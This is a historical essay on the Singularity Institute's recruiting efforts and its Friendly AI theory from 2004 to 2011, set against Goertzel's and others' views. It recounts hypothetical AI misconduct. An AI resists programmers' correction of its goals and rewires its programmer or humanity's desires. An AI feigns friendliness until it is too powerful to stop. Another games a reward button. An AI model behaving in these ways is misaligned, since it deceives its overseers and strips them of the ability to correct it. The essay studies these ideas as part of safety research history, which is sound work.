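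Despite its lack of money, the Institute still recruited people for work other than writing an AI. Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name for their work in March and April, and a group of them met online every Sunday evening to plan. Christian Rovner had been coordinating the volunteers since 2002. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, became advocacy director in April 2004, a part-time role representing the Institute at conferences and writing about its mission. Michael Roy Ames set up a Canadian branch so that Canadian donors could get tax relief. In October the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute became the first members of an advisory board, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey joined them later in the year.

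### Michael Wilson and the question of team size

The Institute's only new AI researcher in 2004 was Michael Wilson, whom it named an associate researcher on 1 June. He was probably the second confirmed team member in Emerson's bulletin, published two weeks earlier. A Michael Wilson also appears in its list of donors, with a gift of $200. If this was the same person, he donated shortly before joining.

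Wilson doubted that the AI needed much of a team. In September 2005 he joined a discussion on "seedaiwannabees", an email list evidently for people who hoped to do this kind of work, and Corwin (2005) copied his remarks to SL4 in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*. Wilson expected a single theorist to design the first AGI, perhaps with a group of programmers to carry out instructions and build the less important parts. He thought AGI was too hard to explain, and too hard to divide into modules, for several people to design it together. He had tried to design one with others, and wrote that "it just doesn't work for nontrivial designs", at least while the field was so young.

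Wilson did not say whether the collaboration had been with Yudkowsky, though he had been the Institute's second researcher for over a year. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a mind would not divide neatly into parts, but he concluded that if one person was responsible for the whole design, the other programmers only had to be good engineers, not geniuses. The requirements page makes sense if Yudkowsky was right, but much less if Wilson was.

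Justin Corwin disagreed with Wilson. He could think of nobody who had produced both the theory and the final design of anything so complicated alone. His example was Google, whose founders did not design the cluster of computers it ran on, its file system or the software that made its answers fast, even though it looks like one simple idea by two graduate students. Those systems shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin accepted that an AI would need more central planning than most software, but he thought one person was too likely to make conceptual mistakes, get stuck or run out of ideas. That matters even more to a project that must not make a mistake, though Corwin's argument was not about safety.

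Yudkowsky wanted a tightly knit team, and he and Emerson settled in neighbouring cities when the Institute moved to Silicon Valley. But Wilson was still in Britain that September, according to Corwin, so the Institute's two AI researchers lived on different continents.

### Other AGI projects with little money

Corwin signed his message with the web address of Adaptive AI, a Los Angeles company founded by the entrepreneur Peter Voss. It was one of two small AGI projects that recruited from the same circle of people as the Institute. In December 2002 Voss advertised for one or two full-time people to design and run tests for a system his company was already building (*Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss 2002). He offered mostly shares and "satisfaction", with a little cash.

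The other was Goertzel's project, Novamente, which grew out of Webmind, a company that had as many as 45 people working on an AI before it ran out of money in April 2001. In February 2002 Goertzel told SL4 that eight people in the United States and Brazil had written about a fifth of the new system (Goertzel 2002, *New Novamente team members sought*). He could not pay newcomers a salary, but he could offer them shares in a company that made no significant profit and first claim on a paid job if funding arrived.

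Goertzel was not optimistic about finding anyone. Several people had tried to join over the previous year, and only one had partly succeeded. The ideas were difficult, few people could afford to work full-time without pay, and the existing members had worked together for four years and communicated so concisely that outsiders struggled to keep up. He thought the system would take three to five years to finish and test, but that five to ten excellent recruits could cut this to one or two.

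Goertzel's requirements were much more concrete than the Institute's. He wanted skilled C and C++ programmers, another mathematician, someone who had implemented programming languages, and a cognitive scientist who could criticise the whole design. Ten to fifteen hours a week would be enough. Recruits would sign a non-disclosure agreement, read design documents for a couple of months and then do a small project, and those who did it well would join the team. Goertzel explained that this trial kept his team from wasting time on intelligent people who lacked the right skills. He mentioned no other harm from a bad recruit, whereas the Institute thought one could do far more harm than that.

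He was still short of money almost three years later. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, complained that Novamente had survived largely by selling narrower AI products and that this was "not the right way to build a thinking machine". He said it needed a small group working on AGI full-time. His colleague David Hart had just launched a drive to raise $80,000 and find paid and unpaid programmers. They hoped to finish a version by the end of 2005 that could control a character in a simulated world and talk with others there.

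Lack of money slowed Novamente, but it still had a team of eight and a growing body of code, so lack of money cannot fully explain why the Institute had neither. Goertzel had some advantages, since his colleagues had come together at a company that could then pay them, and he had software that customers would buy. But he also had work to give a newcomer. The Institute would not let anyone begin building its AI until the theory of Friendliness was ready, so it had no unfinished program to improve and no obvious trial project to assign.

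Yudkowsky did not see the other projects as a reason to start coding. He wrote around 2010 that Goertzel and Voss were working on AGI, not Friendly AI, and that the two problems were "not on the same planet or even in the same galaxy". He also doubted that either project would succeed at AGI. He thought that writing code was easy and that the hard part was knowing which code to write. In 2002 Goertzel had claimed to be considerably further along than the Institute, but conceded that only success or failure would show whether he was going in the right direction. Goertzel had estimated that his system would be finished by 2007 at the latest, but it was not finished by then.

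### How the search ended

The search seems to have lapsed without any announcement. In late 2005 Wikipedia's article still listed only Yudkowsky and Wilson as researchers. The Institute was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java "when a full-scale implementation effort is launched", with no date for the launch. It did hire another full-time employee that August, but this was Anissimov, who moved to California to continue his advocacy work.

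Around 2010, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once expected to start coding within a few years, and added "HAH!" in brackets. He wrote that he could not sit down and write a Friendly AI at that time, six years after the Institute had described its design as nearly complete. He had also stopped caring much about which programming language to use. He said that anyone able to write an AI at all could write the code in C, "because AI is not a coding problem".

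## The theory of Friendliness that had to come before any code

In February 2002 Yudkowsky still thought Friendliness was a tenth of the work of building a seed AI. Two years later the Institute would not let anyone start on the rest of the work until the theory of Friendliness was ready. Yudkowsky had concluded that a small mistake in an AI's goals could kill everyone, and that he did not yet know how to avoid making one.

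### The goal architecture of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would make mistakes, including mistakes about the AI's ultimate goals, which he called supergoals. He used "subgoals" for the goals an AI pursues only as a means to its supergoals. A mistaken subgoal does little lasting harm, because an AI that learns that the subgoal doesn't serve its supergoals has good reason to drop it.

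A mistaken supergoal is much worse, because an AI that is certain of its supergoals has a motive to stop the programmers from correcting their mistake. Suppose an AI is certain of three supergoals and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI now wants all three, and it predicts that its future self will work for only two of them if it allows the change, so it blocks the change.

Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its supergoals as guesses about something outside itself, roughly what its programmers were trying to describe. A programmer's objection would then be evidence that the AI had guessed wrong, so the AI would have a reason to listen to it.

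He illustrated the design with four short dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. In the first, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and it won't let him revise its goals because that would mean fewer copies. In the second, he has added a higher goal, which the AI interprets as making him satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain to be satisfied with anything. In the third, the AI understands that its goals should follow from what a sane programmer wants, and it accepts his correction, but it has already converted the Midwest while they were talking. In the fourth, the two have rehearsed such situations. The AI reasons that a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks him what he meant.

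Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to recover from errors in its basic design. It would trace its goals back to the intentions behind them and treat anything that had interfered along the way as a fault. If it meant to type "friendly" and found a stray "q" in the middle of the word, it would delete the "q". In the same way, it would repair a bug or a badly designed goal system to match what the programmers had been trying to build.

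All this describes in ordinary English how an AI should behave, and says much less about how to program it. Yudkowsky knew that a partial version would fail, because an AI with adjustable goals and no other safeguards would probably pursue whatever signal adjusted them. By May 2004 Emerson was calling the book an "informal precursor" to a formal theory that the Institute was still developing.

One of the book's safeguards, a "flight recorder", was also too expensive for the Institute. It would keep a tamper-proof record of every input to the AI from its first moment, so that people could reconstruct any past state and check whether the AI had decided to hide something. Yudkowsky expected that only very large, well-funded projects could afford one. The cheaper substitute was a readable log of the AI's thoughts, which the AI would have to help build.

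### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky later dated his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of several 2008 essays about his earlier mistakes, he recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing what they would have done if they had worked. He had never come close to running such a program, but that did not reassure him, because he had fully intended to build one. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how.

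He had noticed the problem of Friendliness long before, but had not really believed he could fail at it. He had compared his project with its rivals and argued carefully for going ahead at full speed. In 2002 he came to think the comparison was irrelevant, because if a safe AI has to meet some fixed standard, even the best project can fall short of it and kill everyone. He described the problem as a "sheer blank wall", and thought the only safe rule would have been not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

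He found this hard to say partly because saying it lowered his status. Other researchers respected people who had code, or who said they would have code once they had funding. He thought the field had no place for someone who intended to build an AGI, did not know how, and was trying to find out. Goertzel replied in the comments that this was simply theoretical AI research, and that many academics did it.

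The essay is a recollection written six years later, and it only partly matches what the Institute did. The Institute asked for programmers in April 2003, and in May 2004 it announced that its AI design was nearly complete. Yudkowsky may have stopped thinking he was ready while still expecting to be ready within a few years.

### The policy of May 2004

Emerson's bulletin made the rule official policy. The Institute would not start a project with a major potential for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) unless it had proof that the net result would be good. Emerson stated the rule less strictly elsewhere in the bulletin, telling donors that the theory had to be "sufficiently complete" before the AI project could responsibly begin.

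The Institute itself said that a seed AI carried this kind of risk, so the policy applied to the one project the Institute existed to carry out. Hiring more programmers could not satisfy the policy, and more money could help only if it paid for theory. The Institute could recruit a team while it waited for the theory, but it could not set a date for the team to start.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay from the same month, shows how far away that date was. It divided Friendly AI into three problems. The easiest was keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky called "relatively straightforward" in theory. Choosing something good for the AI to do was harder. The hardest was specifying a goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces,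 and one that people rewarded by pressing a button might fill it with ever-larger records of its total reward.

Most of the essay is about the second problem, what Yudkowsky would do with an AI if he solved the harder one. He felt obliged to explain this, but he compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the revolution. Emerson had told supporters that month that the formal theory was making strong progress, but Yudkowsky still had the hardest part of it ahead of him.

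### What the AI was to compute

Yudkowsky's proposal rests on a distinction between what people decide and what they would want if they understood the situation. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

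The AI was to work out the volition of the whole human species, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The wish to be a better person matters because people have desires they would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would later be horrified by the killing, the AI should not count Steve's death as part of what Fred wants.

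Such predictions could easily go wrong, so the AI was to measure how uncertain they were, how far people contradicted themselves, and how hard it would be to explain the result to people. It would need much stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagined the AI extrapolating people living today so far that it predicted, with 80% probability, that their future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not then fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down.

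This scheme was attractive because the programmers would not have to settle moral philosophy. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed a few great moral principles for AIs never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. His AI would be only a starting point, and humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace it. He wrote in a June 2004 message to the SL4 list that the replacement might not even be a Friendly AI.

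He justified including everyone by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would want the other to trust its own present beliefs. Each would advise the other to rely on what people would think if they knew more, and to include the whole world, and he decided to follow that advice himself.

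The starting point still had to be good enough to put the question to humanity correctly. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but he doubted this would be easy to do safely. A person from 1800 would have found much of 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, and a judge from the present might reject a good future for similar reasons.

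He declared parts of the essay obsolete two days after writing them, and warned that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the idea improved on the earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that it still neglected the politics of the years before a superintelligence. The idea survived, and Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated it for specialists in machine ethics as a system that would discover people's considered goals instead of following a moral theory written by programmers.

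### Why a nearly right goal could be a disaster

The Institute's case that the problem is hard begins with the number of things people care about. Yudkowsky represented human values, very roughly, as a sum:

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x)

Here x is a possible future and each term is one human drive, such as safety, liberty or fun. The number 245 was an illustration. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms and no reason to protect the other 235. If liberty is not on the list, the AI will give up any amount of it for slightly more safety.

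An obvious alternative to the list, telling the AI to satisfy people's desires whatever they are, also fails, as Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Luke Muehlhauser was by then the Institute's executive director. The AI they considered has the task of making the total satisfaction of human desires as large as possible.

1. A single person's preferences often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies all of them.
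2. Different people's desires conflict, so satisfying one person can mean frustrating another.
3. The AI can raise the total either by changing the world to suit people's desires or by changing their desires to suit the world.
4. Changing the desires removes the conflicts and costs less than maintaining a utopia. The AI rewires everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

By the AI's own measure this is a complete success. It is also the same failure as in Yudkowsky's second dialogue of 2001, except that it affects all of humanity instead of the programmer. In Muehlhauser and Helm's account, other simple goals fail too. An AI that minimizes human suffering would painlessly kill everyone, and one that maximizes pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny minds repeating a single pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories based on what people would want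 under ideal conditions, a group that includes Yudkowsky's proposal.

Muehlhauser and Helm stated explicitly that these thought experiments assume an AI that has nearly unlimited power and follows its instructions literally, without human common sense. Both assumptions are necessary, because a weak AI with a bad goal would be a nuisance that people could switch off, and a powerful one that shared human common sense would not rewire anybody. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that giving a powerful AI even a carefully designed friendly goal was dangerous.

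A good goal must also survive self-modification. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether he was demanding a certainty that no human could have. He said he was not. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI had this property when it started. The proof could assume that the computer's transistors worked properly. He also wanted a mathematical account of how the AI would reason about changing itself. In 2004 he had thought this part relatively easy in theory, but he changed his mind. It later became the main subject of MIRI's mathematical research, which ran into a difficulty that researchers called the Löbian obstacle.

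Yudkowsky asked for a proof because he did not think testing would be enough. He had pointed out in 2001 that an AI with the wrong goals that understood its situation would probably realize it should act friendly until it was too powerful to stop. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then be weak evidence of how it would behave later, when its makers could no longer correct it. They also might not survive a first failure, so they could not count on learning from their mistakes as most engineers do.

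### Knowing which code to write

Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, thought this order of work would defeat its own purpose. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. The Institute was one small group among many, and it was working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. He wrote that if the Institute was not first, its work was unlikely to affect the future.

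Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was a kind of AGI research with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable. He said he could not see what the problem required until he stopped thinking about his rivals and the time pressure. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, added that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg replied that if somebody else launched the first AGI, it would kill people no matter how committed they were to Friendliness.

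Legg had found a conflict within the plan. The argument for building first required the Institute to be both safe and fast, but the 2004 policy gave safety unlimited priority. That policy could stop the Institute from causing a catastrophe, but it could not stop anyone else from causing one. Nesov suggested one solution that would not require the Institute to build an AI itself. It could persuade the leading project to let a Friendliness team work on its design before launch.

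In a 2009 discussion of the Institute's fellowships, somebody asked why it was not trying to be first, or recruiting from companies such as Google and Intel. Yudkowsky admitted in this discussion that he could not yet write a Friendly AI, and he called it futile to start coding before knowing which code to write. He thought that people who rushed ahead had often discovered that they did not know what to write, but that none of them had learned what to write by rushing ahead. He already knew that he did not know what to write, and did not need to spend five years coding to find that out.

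The theory was hard for outsiders to check. Another participant in the discussion had followed Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The Institute's circle considered this work a necessary part of the groundwork for the proof of Friendliness that the policy required. The description published so far gave the participant an intuitive understanding and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws.

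### Goertzel's case for learning by building

Goertzel rejected both the Institute's fear and its remedy. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), he identified four premises behind the claim that an AGI without provable safety would very probably end the human race.

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
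- An AGI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, in what he called a "hard takeoff".
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first reasonably plausible and had much less confidence in the others. Human values had changed greatly over history and taken many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to study weaker systems. He was more worried that malicious people would use early AGIs for destruction.

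He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise. A proof about Friendliness also needs a mathematical definition of something people understand mostly through experience. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. In the IEET version of the essay, he called Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition "a very science-fictional and incredibly infeasible idea".

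His alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) developed this into a programme for making friendly AGI more likely, though not guaranteed. They wanted AGIs to learn ethics from people in stages, as children do, and to improve themselves slowly at first, with people closely involved. They also wanted to start soon, before powerful hardware let less scrupulous builders rush ahead by brute force.

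Goertzel's approach gave programmers work to do, and its experiments would give researchers evidence that thought experiments cannot. But researchers may learn little from artificial toddlers about a mind that can outwit its teachers. If an AI can hide its goals, as Yudkowsky feared, the experiments might be especially reassuring when their results are unreliable. Goertzel's answer depends on gradual progress, which would give researchers time to notice new kinds of behaviour as they appeared. He admitted that he could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff.

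The Institute was slow to give Goertzel the rigorous argument he wanted. In March 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that Anissimov had promised him one after the 2010 post, but that nobody at the Institute, including Anissimov and Yudkowsky, had produced it. He added that when he asked for arguments, people tended to send him to Yudkowsky's blog. Muehlhauser replied, "I have the same complaint." He wished that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written a formal version ten years earlier, and pointed to two new papers he had co-written since joining the Institute in September 2011. One was his paper with Helm, under an earlier title.

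Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a highly intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Goertzel's example was an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. His intuition was that a real mind would drift away from such a goal as it changed through contact with the world, though he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser thought the AI would probably keep the goal, because changing it would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel's intuition is a weaker form of Yudkowsky's belief in the 1990s that greater intelligence brings better values. Yudkowsky had stopped relying on that belief, so he needed a theory of how to give an AI the right values from the start.

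Goertzel agreed with most of the other new paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, including its claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. But he was not satisfied with it, pointing out that it argued neither that an AGI without provable safety would almost certainly kill everyone nor that anyone could build a provably Friendly one.

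## Recruiting through essays, conferences and fellowships, 2006–2011

The Institute had advertised for programmers without managing to form a team, and under the 2004 rule a team would have had no code to write yet. It needed people who could help find the theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky decided that very few people knew enough to see why the problem mattered, and that he would have to teach people first.

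### The essays and LessWrong

In late 2006 Yudkowsky began writing about errors in human reasoning on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He finished the main series in 2009, the year he started LessWrong. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) he wrote that "after years of bogging down" he had turned to "creating rationalists". He did not expect all of them to join his own project, and he thought trying to reserve them all for it could backfire.

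In 2011 he said that he had spent a few years "beating my head against the wall" trying to get other people involved, and had then gone back to explain the basics. One was scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a huge harm than about a small one. Until people knew about such biases, he said, saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases. He thought the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining the basics.

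Recruiting this way was slow. In April 2003 Yudkowsky first proposed a book on rationality as a way to reach programmers, and in 2011 he was still writing one. He still intended to build an AI, but first he planned to finish the book, study mathematics for at least a year, and then work on the decision theory of AIs that modify themselves. After that he would "implement it and run the AI".

Carl Shulman, one of the Institute's researchers, wrote in late 2011 that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of its work on Friendly AI, but that the essays and the book had kept him heavily occupied for several years, partly in order to recruit a larger team. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in LessWrong's discussions of decision theory, pointed out that the effort had apparently produced no full-time Friendly AI researchers. Shulman replied that growing numbers of very talented people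 in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that some were taking PhDs in AI.

### The Singularity Summit

The Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel. About 600 people attended the second, in San Francisco, according to *Reason* magazine (2007). For *SIAI—An Examination*, Brandon Reinhart (2011) went through the Institute's tax filings to help himself and others decide whether to donate. He found that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The Institute began charging admission and accepting sponsors in 2008, and the event made a surplus in 2010.

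Reinhart considered the Summit a particular success. He had expected it to lose money, and he valued the press coverage and contacts it brought. But he wrote that the Summit would not itself solve problems or test theories. The Institute still depended on a few rich supporters, despite its growing public profile. In 2007 Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra together gave it $323,000, most of its donations that year.

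The Summit did less to win over experts. In February 2011 Karnofsky told the Institute that many impressive people had loose connections with it, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few of them explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

### Interns and Visiting Fellows

The Institute began taking summer interns in 2008. The following summer, 15 LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk. That December, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited others to come at any time of year. The Institute would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but give no other stipend. Salamon's *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) offered stays of between a week and three months.

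Salamon's 2009 list of projects began with research on decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". It also included planning a popular book, improving LessWrong's wiki, making videos, and writing academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve itself. One participant in the first summer described their five weeks there in the discussion under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The work included the Summit's website, papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and The Uncertain Future, a site that calculated the implications of the probabilities visitors assigned to events.

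The 2004 requirements page was for programmers who would write the AI itself. Salamon asked for people who could write "(non-AI) software", and for managers, extraverts, good writers and people with legal training. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one of 14 optional traits. In her 2010 invitation, she also mentioned a tendency to win mathematics competitions. A reader who had taught high-school students objected that those who were good at competitions and little else often attempted only problems they were confident they could solve, a habit that did not suit work on the theory of Friendliness.

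The programme cost about $15,000 a month. Jasen Murray, who ran it, and his colleagues told Karnofsky that it had mostly been a way to bring interesting people to the Institute for a few months, and that donations had almost covered its cost. It was due to end in its existing form in March 2011, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow from June to mid-August. The Institute's August 2011 strategic plan proposed encouraging a new organisation to take over this kind of teaching. The fellowships brought the Institute more helpers, but few of the fellowship projects required work on AI design.

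### Goertzel as director of research

Goertzel was the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, at least nominally. He was also running two companies, Novamente and the bioinformatics firm Biomind, according to a biography from the period, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*. Someone at the Institute later wrote that Goertzel had never received a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas. The same person wrote that Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund one of Goertzel's projects, "but that's it".

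That project was OpenCog, which the Institute and Novamente funded together, according to radical_negative_one's *Ben Goertzel* in LessWrong's wiki. One insider explained both OpenCog and Goertzel's appointment as attempts to gain credibility. By this account, the Institute backed OpenCog because people had said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and it appointed Goertzel, who had a PhD and had taught at universities, because they had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. The insider wrote that "nothing changes" in both cases.

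Goertzel's influence is clearest in the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a research programme that was still circulating in April 2011. In its first phase the Institute would work on theory and tools, and in the second it would concentrate on designing and engineering an AGI. The tools drew heavily on existing projects:

- AGISim, a simulated three-dimensional world where researchers could test an AI's intelligence by having it play tag or copy structures built from blocks, and test its ethics by putting it among other agents.
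- A parser for Lojban, an artificial language based on logic, so that people could talk to early AIs with little ambiguity.
- A translation of Mizar, a library of mathematical knowledge, into a format that theorem-proving programs could use. The Institute thought one qualified person could do this in six months.

The Institute meant to share such tools with "the AGI research community at large". This was hard to reconcile with its view that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could be dangerous, which its representatives explained to Karnofsky in February 2011. When he asked for everything the Institute was doing, they mentioned none of these three tools. Goertzel's directorship had produced an open-source project that the Institute soon stopped supporting, and a research programme that it mostly did not carry out.

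### The technical work

Yudkowsky's main collaborator on AI theory was Marcello Herreshoff, who had trained for mathematics competitions. The two had worked together for a year, and as of 2011 Herreshoff was studying at Stanford and joining him in the summers. Yudkowsky said he had seen Herreshoff prove in 30 seconds a result he himself had failed to prove in an hour. He thought his own strength was a sense of which results were true. When he looked at one of Herreshoff's conclusions and said it was wrong, he was correct perhaps half the time.

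Their subject was how an AI could rewrite itself and still keep its goals. The story of Gandhi refusing the pill makes it plausible that an AI would want to keep its goals, but Yudkowsky could not turn the story into a proof. Standard decision theory tells an agent to pick the action with the best expected result, but he said it went into infinite loops when the agent considered changing the part of itself that makes such changes. A visitor to the Institute's house thought, but wasn't certain, that he and Herreshoff had also tried to express Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal about humanity's extrapolated wishes mathematically. The Institute did not publish the details.

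Peter de Blanc, a Visiting Fellow, did publish a paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009), about an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. He showed that, under certain assumptions, such an agent cannot rank its options by expected utility if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, because the sums that should give the expected values do not settle on any number. This is a problem for anyone who wants to specify an AI's goals mathematically, but identifying it is a long way from designing a Friendly AI.

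By February 2011 de Blanc was a research fellow, receiving room, board and $1,500 a month. He and Steve Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on AGI and were preparing demonstrations for a conference. The Visiting Fellows were trying to model friendliness and to formalize updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations.

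Most of the other work that Reinhart lists for 2009 was about forecasting, ethics or strategy. Shulman presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions, and two more on machine ethics with Tarleton and Henrik Jonsson. This work could help persuade academics that the problem was serious. But the Institute had to solve the problem of stable goals before it could write any code, and the two people working on that were a man busy with a book and a student who was free in the summer.

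### Money in February 2011

When Karnofsky asked about costs, Murray and his colleagues put total expenses at about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, more than three times what the Atkinses had once paid him. Michael Vassar, the president, earned $60,000, Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. At $15,000 a month, the Fellows programme would have cost $180,000 over a full year, more than twice Yudkowsky's salary.

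The Institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let it do substantially more, its representatives answered that they had no "immediate plans for more funding", though they were considering better living and working quarters and liked to have a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire. Vassar also wanted money for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, but the group might not be part of the Institute.

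They expected a Friendly AI project to be far more expensive. It could cost several million dollars a year once the Institute had "the right groundwork and the right team". Even $3 million would have been more than four times the Institute's income. The Institute could not have paid for the project in 2011, but by its own account it was not yet ready to start one, so it expected lack of money to be an obstacle later.

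Reinhart found that the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts, and that its reserves would not cover a year's spending. He expected it to struggle to pay for recruiting top programmers and academics. Somebody with a family and a good job offer could not easily live on room, board and $1,500 a month. Higher salaries might have attracted people who never contacted the Institute.

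Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, discussed the Institute's funding with Karnofsky that May (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He thought the obvious use for more was to scale up "the search for the answers". In January 2012 Karnofsky added a comment to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that the Institute had since implied it could use more money, but had shown no interest in spelling out how.

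Shulman wrote in late 2011 that, given abundant funding, the Institute could over time assemble "pretty competent researchers" from people he already knew. He meant people with PhDs from the best departments, or mathematics competition results that one person in 100,000 could match. He was less confident that it could attract a large share of the world's best talent in the field unless its recruiting became much more successful. For comparison, he noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates. If he was right, the Institute mainly lacked the money for a competent team, but needed more than money to build the exceptional team it wanted.

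### How secrecy hurt recruiting

In late 2011, a critic told Muehlhauser that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research, and asked what he would do about its lack of rigour. Shulman answered that several academics valued its work, but conceded that it had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with universities. He added that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought would help people build AGI. Shulman wrote that "problems in recruiting and the policies of secrecy seem like the big issues here."

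When Karnofsky asked why the Institute had no patents or commercial products, its representatives gave their usual reason, that they might help an unfriendly AI arrive first. Karnofsky suggested that a team with unique insights could sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. This would earn the team money and prestige and test whether its insights worked. The representatives broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question among themselves.

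The policy made it difficult for good researchers to tell whether the Institute was worth joining. A mathematician choosing where to work usually reads a group's papers and asks colleagues about them. The Institute had published few technical papers, and the people best able to judge its work on self-modifying AI had not seen it. Donors had the same difficulty. Karnofsky said he knew little about AI, so he looked at how better-qualified people reacted to the Institute's arguments, and found that they mostly ignored or disagreed with them.

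Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn published. He thought the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it probably would not apply to what actually happened. A more precise account would have given him something definite to criticize, even if it had not persuaded him.

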